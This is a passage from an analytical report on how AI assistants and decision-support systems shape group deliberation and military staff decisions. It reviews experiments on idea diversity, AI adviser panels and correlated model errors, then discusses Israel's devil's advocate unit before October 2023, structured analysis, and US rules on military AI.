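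Teams that first got the assistant during selection used it to start searching again. They used 29 per cent of their queries in that stage to ask for new ideas, compared with 11 per cent for teams that had the assistant from the start. Only 5 per cent of their final text matched anything from the search stage, compared with 22 per cent for teams without AI. They submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without AI, but the average quality was not detectably higher.

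About 10 per cent of the assistant's late suggestions went into the final document without anyone posting them in the team chat, compared with 4 per cent of its early ones. Each member's private conversation with the assistant produces information that the others do not have, so a staff whose members each consult their own assistant could create new hidden profiles.

For a commander who will carry out only one plan, the best proposal matters more than the average. When teams were compared by their best proposal, those with late access to AI scored 0.43 points higher than those with no AI. The lead of early over late access shrank to 0.22 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison somewhat favours late access, because a team that submits more proposals has more chances of a lucky rating. Even so, a late set of options may be worth having if someone has time to compare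 them.

The experiment also protected the teams from settling too early. The instructions told them not to make final decisions in the first 15 minutes, and the platform enforced the stages. Nobody could ask for the best product in the first minute, accept the answer and stop, much as a hurried staff officer might. The researchers had also configured the assistant to offer as many ideas as possible during search and to help refine and screen them during selection, so early and late teams differed in the kind of help they received as well as its timing.

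Fu, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI*, studied a less structured setting by interviewing nine students from a ten-week course in which teams made songs with AI tools. The tools produced ideas quickly but shortened the preparation stage, when people normally learn about the field, and could move a team quickly to refining the ideas it already had. The students also struggled to choose among the many outputs because they knew too little about music production to judge them. Nine interviews without a comparison group cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest that the enforced search stage may have mattered a good deal in the Chinese experiment.

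Huang and colleagues also gave a fifth set of teams the assistant during search, with a note on every answer warning that AI output was only a starting point and might be inaccurate or incomplete. The share of final text that closely matched the assistant's output fell from 65 to 47 per cent, but the ratings did not change detectably.

### Diversity within one team and across many

An AI assistant can give each team more options while making the teams' options more alike. Suppose ten teams without AI have four ideas each, with no two the same across the teams, for a total of 40. With an assistant, each team has 20 ideas, but they all come from the same set of 25, so the ten teams together have 15 fewer ideas than before.

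Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School reanalysed earlier experiments in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. In one experiment, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*, 6 per cent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 per cent of the ideas from people who did not. An idea counted as unique only if it overlapped with no other idea in the set, and the comparison group could search the web, according to Axios' *Study* (2025). Nine ChatGPT users independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

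Each participant submitted only one idea, so the result does not show how many different toys one person or team could have produced with ChatGPT. The measure is also strict, because one similar idea anywhere in the set stops an idea from counting as unique. The participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. GPT-4's ideas were already more varied than GPT-3.5's, but still much less varied than people's. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* adds that ChatGPT can make individual ideas more creative. *AI and jobs*, a review of the wider literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), describes the same trade-off between better individual performance and less collective diversity in several fields.

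The two kinds of diversity can move in opposite directions. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared people's choices with those of AI agents acting on their behalf. In one study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from lists of 150. An agent that knew nothing about the person chose much more popular items than people did, which made users' selections more alike. But its selection for each user covered a slightly wider range than the user's own. An agent given a summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose less popular items than the person did, but from a narrower range of tastes.

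In an earlier study with 1,000 Facebook users, both agents made people more alike and covered fewer topics, so the pattern is not entirely stable. Preferences, such as liking a popular film, also can't be wrong in the way plans can. The studies are still useful because they measure variety within a set separately from differences between sets. A commander with one staff mostly needs variety within that staff's set of plans. A general who asks three headquarters for separate plans, as a check on each, needs the three sets to differ from one another. If all three headquarters use the same assistant, each set may look varied even though the three are nearly the same.

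### Panels of one, three and five advisers

People often consult several advisers to guard against one bad one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this strategy with 260 online workers in Japan, each working alone with a panel of one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each prediction, they gave an initial answer, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer.

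The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of questions, and each was right in exactly 70 per cent of cases. A language model wrote only their explanations. Without advice, participants were right in about 64 per cent of cases.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68 per cent compared with 64 per cent. Panel size made no clear difference to predictions of reoffending. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one on any task, although with about 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small gain.

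The level of agreement among the advisers affected people more than the number of advisers. For panels of five, the table below shows how often people who at first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Prediction | All five agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

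Confidence followed the same pattern. With three advisers, people became more confident when the panel was unanimous and less confident when it split. On income, for instance, average confidence on a 0-to-6 scale rose from 3.9 to 4.4 after unanimous advice and fell from 3.5 to 3.3 after a split. With five advisers, accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split, where some participants apparently could not tell whom to believe.

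When one adviser on a panel of three dissented, people were less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. On income, people whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong majority 21 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60 per cent of the time when one adviser dissented. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the majority's right answer 90 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46 per cent when one adviser dissented. People who had first disagreed with the panel ended up right in roughly half of cases, with or without a dissenter.

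Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, although Tsuchiya and Baba call it overreliance, a term that does fit the cases where a participant gave up a right answer. Someone who is right 64 per cent of the time should usually defer even to one adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time, and unanimous panels were right more often than that. The experimenters also did not choose when the advisers would disagree. Panels probably split more often on difficult cases, so some of the difference between unanimous and split panels may reflect the difficulty of the cases. Another 88 participants saw the advisers with human faces and names, which changed neither the participants' accuracy nor how often they followed the advice.

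### What several similar advisers are worth

If the decision trees had made independent errors, the majority would have been right 78 per cent of the time in panels of three and 84 per cent in panels of five. People did worse partly because they did not always follow the majority. Each additional tree also added less information than an independent one would have, because all the trees had learned from the same 500 cases.

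Statistics offers a way to measure this loss for advisers who estimate a number, such as how many hours a bridge will stay above water. Suppose n advisers have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent advisers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of advisers:

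n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five advisers with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | Three advisers | Five advisers | Twenty advisers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many advisers join. At a correlation of 0.6, a sixth similar adviser raises it only from 1.47 to 1.50. Adding an equally accurate adviser whose errors are unrelated to the others' instead raises it to 2.47, provided that the decision-maker weights the new adviser and the original five properly. Even an independent adviser with twice the error variance raises it to 1.97. A phone call to someone on the river bank may therefore be more useful than another program that reads the same data.

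Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the three most accurate models may therefore get three with similar weaknesses.

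The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the problem, because good test questions include a tempting wrong answer that even people who had never met would often choose. But the reason models fail together matters little to someone who wants to use several of them to check one another.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed on a question about the Colombian legal system picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. If the 15 had been independent and each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority would have been right on more than 99 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote was a form of option filtering that sometimes removed the right answer. In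 practice, though, nobody knows in advance which model will be best or which dissenter is right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions that had since been resolved. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 on ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which would make five models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

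Both figures probably overstate how much the models' flaws have in common. Spiro calculates each model's error by subtracting the actual outcome, 0 or 1, from its forecast, so all three errors contain the same outcome. Suppose events happen 40 per cent of the time, and several forecasters who know nothing about them independently give probabilities scattered around 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. The résumé figure has a similar weakness, because any mistake in the human rating enters every model's error. Averaging the models' answers would help as little as the correlations imply, but much of the correlation may come from unpredictable events and imperfect ratings.

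Spiro also looked for signs that these shared errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared, but found only a general movement towards the right answer. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models because they were considerably more accurate.

Using one model to check another can hide a shared weakness. Huang and colleagues also had ten language models rate the product proposals. The models' ratings were consistent with one another and were higher for proposals made with AI access. But they were about the same for early and late access, whereas the human experts' ratings differed by 0.59 standard deviations. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, so they may not have been right. Still, an organisation that relied on the ten models would have seen them agree and might never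 have learned that human experts rated the proposals differently.

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike, and so make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model, picked at random from 20, to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 firms had unrelated preferences, almost every applicant would get at least one interview, but with the language models about 20 per cent got none. Not all of these rejections were necessarily errors, because every firm was filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuitable for it. Even so, the simulation shows that having 20 firms gives applicants much less protection against being rejected everywhere than it appears to.

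Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, apply the idea to armies, arguing that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that officers need to recognise deception and surprise. They present no measurements. Doctrine and training already make officers think alike to some extent, and a shared model could add to that or occasionally suggest something that the doctrine leaves out. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

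### What the tasks cannot show about a trained staff

The students in hidden-profile experiments usually have no special roles, so they have no particular reason to expect that another member knows something they do not. A military staff has an engineer, an intelligence officer and a logistics officer, each there to contribute separate knowledge. Later hidden-profile experiments suggest that groups discuss more of the information that only one member has when everyone knows who the expert on each subject is. A trained staff may therefore do better than the students in this respect.

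Rank and haste could have the opposite effect. If a colonel has already said he prefers the bridge, a captain with one fact in favour of the ferry may keep it to herself. Tiredness and short meetings would also make any single fact less likely to come up, and the arithmetic of the three officers shows that the drop is largest for facts known to only one person. None of the AI experiments here included a chain of command or any serious consequence for being wrong.

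The tasks were also simpler than planning. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of the experimental studies they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. The panel experiment, like the West Point aircraft test, gave people both possible answers, so neither option could be removed before they saw it. In the product experiment, a team could miss a good idea, but there was no correct answer to measure the loss against and no enemy to exploit a bad idea. A staff also works for days rather than 40 minutes, so it has more time to notice a mistake or become attached to it.

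The Nellis trial used military personnel, but it counted viable plans and did not measure whether people found the best one. A more direct test would give experienced staffs an exercise in which the best plan depends on facts divided among several officers. Researchers would randomly vary whether an AI draft arrived before the officers pooled those facts, afterwards, or not at all, and then count how many staffs found the best plan. Each staff would supply only one result per exercise, so the researchers would need about 42 staffs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60 to 30 per cent.

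## Attempts to keep alternatives open: appointed critics and withheld advice

Armies and intelligence agencies already try to keep alternatives open, without waiting for such a trial. Some appoint a critic to argue against the prevailing view. Some software designers withhold a machine's advice until people have recorded their own judgement. Israel's military intelligence has used appointed critics for about fifty years, and its critic challenged the prevailing view of Hamas in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023.

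### Israel's devil's advocate

Egypt and Syria's attack in October 1973 surprised Israel, although its military intelligence directorate, Aman, had ample information about their preparations. According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), Aman's officers believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power and that Syria would not attack without Egypt, and they interpreted each new sign of war to fit that belief. Israelis call a fixed assumption of this kind a *conceptzia*. The officers' assumption had seemed confirmed that spring, when Israel prepared for an attack that did not come.

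Israel then set up several alternatives to Aman's assessments. According to Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), the army's regional commands began writing competing assessments, and the foreign ministry and the two other intelligence agencies, Mossad and Shin Bet, gained their own analysts. Inside Aman, a new office was assigned to argue against the directorate's conclusions. It was called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". American agencies tried to build devil's advocacy into their work in the mid-1970s (Marchio, 2023).

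The office criticised the analysis divisions' products and wrote papers arguing the other side. It also examined sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expected. Its memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision-makers, so the analysts it criticised could not stop them. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against his or her own department.

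Kuperwasser ran Aman's research division until 2006, so his favourable account describes a system he helped lead. He concedes that analysts seldom wrote the dissenting memos and suggests that the official assessments already included their views. They may also have thought a memo would be useless or would harm their careers.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024) reviews a less favourable history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to internal documents. They found that the unit worked well when the head of Aman trusted the head of the unit, so the critic depended on the person whose organisation he criticised. Constant objection also strained relations with the analysts, whose conclusions were often too vague to attack. The growing volume of data left the small unit further behind the organisation it was supposed to check. Tamir Hayman, as head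 of Aman, made the unit a civilian body. Hanauer and Connell report that by 2023 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists.

### The warnings of September 2023

The unit's head argued four times in one week that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He did so in written notes on 21 and 26 September, in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and the next day at a meeting chaired by the head of military intelligence. This account comes from a letter he wrote that December. Israel's Channel 12 obtained it, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises it. He wrote the letter after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right, but he gave exact dates and said that both notes went to all the military and political decision-makers, so an inquiry could easily check his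 claims.

He based his warning on his view that Hamas felt threatened by Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia and by signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority. The quoted passages give no date and do not describe a mass invasion. According to a headline cited by Hanauer and Connell, he imagined terrorist attacks and attempted kidnappings.

Others held evidence of how Hamas might attack. Israel had obtained a 40-page Hamas plan for a large-scale assault, known as Jericho Wall, more than a year earlier. On 19 September, two days before the critic's first note, the signals intelligence Unit 8200 issued a dossier on Hamas exercises in raiding towns and taking hostages, according to Fabian's *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF*. A non-commissioned officer in the unit then warned colleagues by e-mail that "the sword is coming".

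The critic had a reason why Hamas might attack soon, and someone else had evidence of how it was training to do so. The two together would have made a stronger case than either alone, but the quoted parts of the critic's letter do not mention the exercises. The situation resembles a hidden profile. According to The Cipher Brief, a former head of the devil's advocate unit said that strategic warning has to draw on all the available sources rather than selected raw reports.

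### Why the assessment held

The official findings agree that Israel did not lack information. The army's inquiry found that commanders had assumed Hamas was neither interested in a large-scale war nor preparing for one, according to the English summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). In November 2025, an expert committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman reported on 25 of the army's investigations. It concluded that professional analysis of the available intelligence could have led to an alert, and listed the failure to deal with Jericho Wall among six main causes.

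These findings explain what the army believed better than why nobody changed its mind. Israel National News reports that the committee thought the army had still not adequately investigated how it handled Jericho Wall and years of intelligence reports. The outlet's summary of the findings does not mention the devil's advocate unit. JNS's *IDF chief takes first step toward holding brass accountable for Oct. 7* reports that the committee rejected five of the 25 investigations, including the one on the conceptzia. The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* reports that the army has since asked a former general to examine how the attack plan was handled.

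All Israel News reports that the army concluded nobody had tried over the years to reassess the beliefs about Hamas. This seems to contradict the critic's four warnings, but both could be true if the army meant a formal review by the people responsible for the assessment. The unit could send its memos to anyone, but no published account describes a rule requiring the research division to answer them. The first known request from a senior leader for an alternative analysis came from the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, in the early hours of 7 October.

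The press accounts and court filings describe how particular warnings failed. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called the non-commissioned officer's scenario "completely imaginary". He denies simply dismissing her. In the filings described in Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*, he says he arranged a discussion to challenge the prevailing view. But he did not invite her, and he scheduled it for after the Jewish holidays. The head of Aman's research division, Amit Saar, says he drafted an urgent warning to the prime minister and planned to send it after Simchat Torah, the holiday on which Hamas attacked.

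Past false alarms also supported the assessment. On the night before the attack, Shin Bet noticed that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet agents discounted this because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier and nothing had followed. Their reasoning was sensible, but the earlier activations may have been preparation for an attack that Hamas called off. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel learned during the war of three earlier occasions when Hamas had come close to a mass invasion, one of them in October 2022. Nobody has confirmed that the 2022 SIM cards were connected to that attempt.

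The agreement on Hamas appears to have been premature by the test used for the flood manager. The rival explanation was plausible, since Israel had the plan and evidence of the training, and there was more than a year to examine it. In July 2022, according to Ynetnews, a senior officer ordered preparations based on the plan, but no action followed. Examining the explanation would also have taken far fewer resources than mobilising reservists. Hanauer and Connell suggest using a wargame to see whether Hamas could carry out the plan. One battalion commander said that an hour's warning would have let him put his troops in position. Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, particularly as Hamas was deliberately deceiving Israel, but the possibility that the plan was serious was enough to justify a wargame.

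### Why an assigned objection is easy to ignore

An official critic has a problem that better staffing would not solve. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 2 per cent, and a critic's job is to argue every month that one is coming. Her objection tells nobody anything, and the chance stays at 2 per cent. Now suppose an analyst warns only when he is worried, which happens in 60 per cent of the months with an attack and 5 per cent of the others. When he warns, the chance rises to

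(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

A commander can learn something from the mere fact that an analyst objects. An official critic is expected to object, so she has to study the critic's argument to learn anything from it, and in a busy week she may not do so.

Experiments suggest that appointed critics can still improve decisions. In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people given a devil's advocate's critique generally made better decisions than people given only an expert's recommendation. A 1986 study by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus in groups of business students. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working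 together. Lower acceptance is a drawback for a commander, who needs her staff to carry out the plan.

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared appointed critics with sincere ones. Groups produced more and better solutions with a person who really disagreed than with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who the group knew believed the case she was arguing. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of further arguments for the view they already held. Hearing the other side may have made them feel that they had considered it.

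The head of the Israeli unit seems to have been in a similar position to the third kind of advocate. He apparently believed his warning, but he delivered it from an office whose job was to disagree, so readers could not easily tell how this memo differed from his others. A unit could reduce the confusion by stating each time whether it believes its argument and how likely it thinks the event is. Nemeth's groups were small and met briefly, so her results may not apply fully to an office that has worked with the same analysts for decades.

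Sternberg and his co-authors, by contrast, think the unit succeeds if it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, even when its own predictions are wrong. By that standard, a warning from the unit should make the analysts state what they would expect to see if they were wrong. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that Aman has since moved intelligence officers closer to the battlefield. This may help warnings like the non-commissioned officer's travel faster, but someone still has to argue about what they mean.

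### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Hanauer and Connell blame the failure partly on Israeli analysts' limited use of structured techniques, which make people consider alternatives in a set order. They cite a RAND study of American intelligence reports, which found that reports using these techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. Covering more outcomes helps counter premature convergence, but the finding is not evidence that the reports were more accurate.

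The best-known technique is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She keeps the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. In the flood case, the table might look like this, with an extra column of invented likelihoods.

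| Evidence | Bridge is safe | Bridge is unsafe | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver crossed at eight without trouble | Consistent | Inconsistent | 1.5 times likelier if safe |
| The spring inspection found no cracks | Consistent | Inconsistent | 1.5 times likelier if safe |
| The river is above the bridge's warning mark | Inconsistent | Consistent | 20 times likelier if unsafe |

There are two items against "unsafe" and one against "safe", so a simple count favours sending the lorries. But if the three items are independent and the odds were even beforehand, the evidence favours "unsafe" by about 9 to 1 (20 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5)). Heuer told analysts to give more weight to evidence that separates the hypotheses well, although a table of ticks and crosses makes it tempting to count instead.

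In a controlled test published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or to work as they liked on a task where the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and the technique may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. In a related study, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who did not use the technique were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 per cent.

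These results weaken the claim that training in this technique would have changed Israel's assessment, but do not rule it out. The experimenters supplied the hypotheses, while Aman's main failure was that few people took the invasion hypothesis seriously. A table that forced analysts to keep "preparing to invade" as a column might have helped, even if they were bad at scoring it. Averaging would not have helped much when nearly everyone shared the same assumption.

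### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

A decision-support system can also be the source of early agreement, so some designers make people give an answer before they see the system's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of slowing down 199 people who were using an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. People either gave their own answer first, had to wait for the advice, or saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But people least liked the designs that worked best, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

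In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice took no longer over the task, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the analyst or the tool is more accurate. Suppose an analyst working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, her errors are unrelated to the tool's, and each question has two possible answers. Suppose also that when she and the tool disagree, she follows the tool 80 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent if she has recorded her own answer first.

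| Tool's accuracy | Final accuracy if she sees the advice first | Final accuracy if she answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 60% | 62% | 64% |

If she answers first, she loses four points with the good tool and gains two with the poor one. Her agreement with the tool is also stronger evidence if she had not seen its answer, a benefit these figures don't include.

Recording an answer first gives people limited protection against several advisers who agree. In the Japanese experiment, the people who gave way to unanimous AI panels had all answered first. The West Point cadets had also answered first, and neither trial can show what would have happened if they hadn't.

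### AI as a critic

Software could also act as devil's advocate, without the career risk a person might face. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding a language model to groups that were already receiving advice from another AI. When the model argued against the AI's recommendation, there were signs that groups relied on the advice more appropriately, and members did not generally report a much heavier workload. Other versions of the model challenged the group's majority instead, and the target of the criticism may matter.

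In a 2025 study, Ian Drosos, Advait Sarkar and Neil Toronto had 24 people draw up shortlists with AI help, some with short criticisms and alternatives beside the AI's suggestions. The criticisms led people to think more critically, though their reactions depended partly on how urgent and important the task was. This is a concern for military use because an officer in a hurry may skip a criticism she needs.

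*Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to counter conformity at the stage where people decide what they want. The tool generates eight concrete options, asks the user to keep three, and then suggests criteria that might explain the choice. The user revises the criteria and gets eight new options designed partly to challenge them. Some users who had seen their decision as a choice between two things found options in between that they had not considered.

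Castañeda and colleagues also want such tools to stop time pressure and power differences from causing premature convergence in groups, for instance by presenting members' ideas on their behalf. They have not shown that the tool does this. Eleven people tried it on decisions in their own lives, with no comparison group. Several forgot ideas between steps, which suggests that a rigid procedure can lose options as well as produce them.

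### Talbert's four safeguards

Talbert, who described the triage trap, proposes four safeguards for military targeting. He has not tested them, but the cases and experiments give some idea of how they might work.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence so far | How it could become a ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people find a target and authorise the strike | An analyst approving her own find | Already common in US practice, but several layers of review missed the error in Minab | The second person trusts the first |
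| The system hides its confidence score until the analyst commits | A high number settling the matter | Indirect, from experiments that hid the whole recommendation | Analysts agree at once to reveal the score |
| The decision-maker gives a reason in one sentence | Approval without thought | Indirect, from experiments on accountability | People paste in the same sentence |
| The system must show competing hypotheses | Option filtering | No direct trial | The system adds rivals that nobody could choose |

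Separating the two roles takes more staff and time. Talbert suggests that small units could use a short break or a second check instead. Either would help only if the second look brought in new evidence.

The second safeguard is weaker than the procedure tested in the experiments behind it. Talbert would show the analyst the AI's recommendation first and withhold only the score, so she would already know which answer to agree with. Withholding both would test her judgement better. An organisation could check whether initial judgements had become a ritual by giving analysts some cases with no recommendation. If they matched the AI on 80 per cent of those cases but on 99 per cent when they could see its answer, this would suggest that they were copying the AI in most of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

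Some evidence supports requiring a reason. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But research on accountability suggests that people who must justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it. A commander who writes her one-sentence reason just before the strike may already have decided. It might be more useful to ask her for a second sentence naming the fact that would change her mind, such as "I would stop if a recent picture showed a playground."

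Only the fourth safeguard directly addresses options that disappear upstream, but it could easily become a formality, as the staffs' throwaway plans did. A system can show two hypotheses, "military compound" and "abandoned compound", and still leave out "school". Testers should therefore check how often the second hypothesis turns out to be correct. If the system gives its alternatives a 20 per cent chance but they are right only one time in a hundred, they are not serious alternatives.

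Talbert acknowledges that people under pressure will find ways round these rules. He also points out that a system favours approval if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it. Making both equally easy would add almost no time.

### When there is no time to object

Talbert would relax some safeguards for missile defence, where a delay can kill the people the crew is protecting. Suppose a battery has one minute before a missile lands. Each attempt to intercept takes 20 seconds and works 70 per cent of the time. With three attempts, the missile gets through 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If the crew spends 20 seconds on a check, it has time for only two attempts, and the missile gets through 9 per cent of the time (0.3²).

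Suppose also that a missile would kill 20 people, that a friendly aircraft carries two, and that the check recognises a friendly aircraft half the time. If one alarm in ten comes from a friendly aircraft, checking every alarm would save about 10 lives per 100 alarms and lose about 113. If five in six alarms do, as in the earlier illustration of the Patriot criteria, checking would save about 86 and lose about 21. Pausing to check can therefore be right even with one minute to decide, if most alarms are false. The crew cannot work this out during an attack, so their commanders have to estimate the false-alarm rate beforehand and set a rule on whether to check.

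Much of the checking can also happen before an alarm. Loading the Patriot battery's missing codes and tightening its missile criteria beforehand would not have used any of the minute the crew had to decide.

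## What rules for decision-support systems require

A missile crew depends on rules for checking alarms that were written beforehand. Analysts and planners have more time, but they also depend on earlier choices, because whoever buys the software and sets the staff's duties largely decides whether the person approving a decision sees a serious alternative. Nearly all the rules for military AI require a person to approve the decision but don't require anyone to show that person the alternatives. The clearest requirement to present alternatives is in an American directive for intelligence analysts, written years before ChatGPT appeared.

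### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012, and the current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the whole department but is not a statute, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews in cases of urgent military need.

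The directive applies only to weapon systems, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it leaves out software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They are broadly right, but the boundary is odd. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds potential targets, points them out to an operator and prioritizes them. The directive therefore covers a tank gunsight that ranks five vehicles for the gunner, but apparently not headquarters software that ranks five hundred buildings.

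No provision requires even the gunsight's designers to show the gunner which candidates the sight ignored or rejected. The designers must make the controls easy to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status, and use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. An audit might help an investigator find a missing target afterwards.

The phrase "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. This is sensible for a policy that must cover both a missile battery with a minute to fire and a planned attack on a fixed building, but it also makes it hard for an inspector to use the phrase to show that a 20-second review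 was too short.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no updated text seems to have become public. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, since it has disclosed little about how it applies the existing version, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

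Some analysts want the revision to go further. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's article calls only for the Pentagon to clarify where AI agents that propose courses of action belong.

Either change would close the gap in scope without protecting alternatives. If the directive had covered Maven before the Minab strike, each reviewer would have had to exercise appropriate judgement over a record that listed the school as a Guard facility. A conscientious reviewer with only that record could have met the requirement and still approved the target.

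### What other governments have agreed

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, has a wider scope. The State Department explains that it covers decision-support systems. The declaration has no legal force, but governments that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Such training might have helped the Patriot crews, whose instructors had taught them to trust the system. It would be less help to an officer reviewing a list from which the software had already removed the alternatives.

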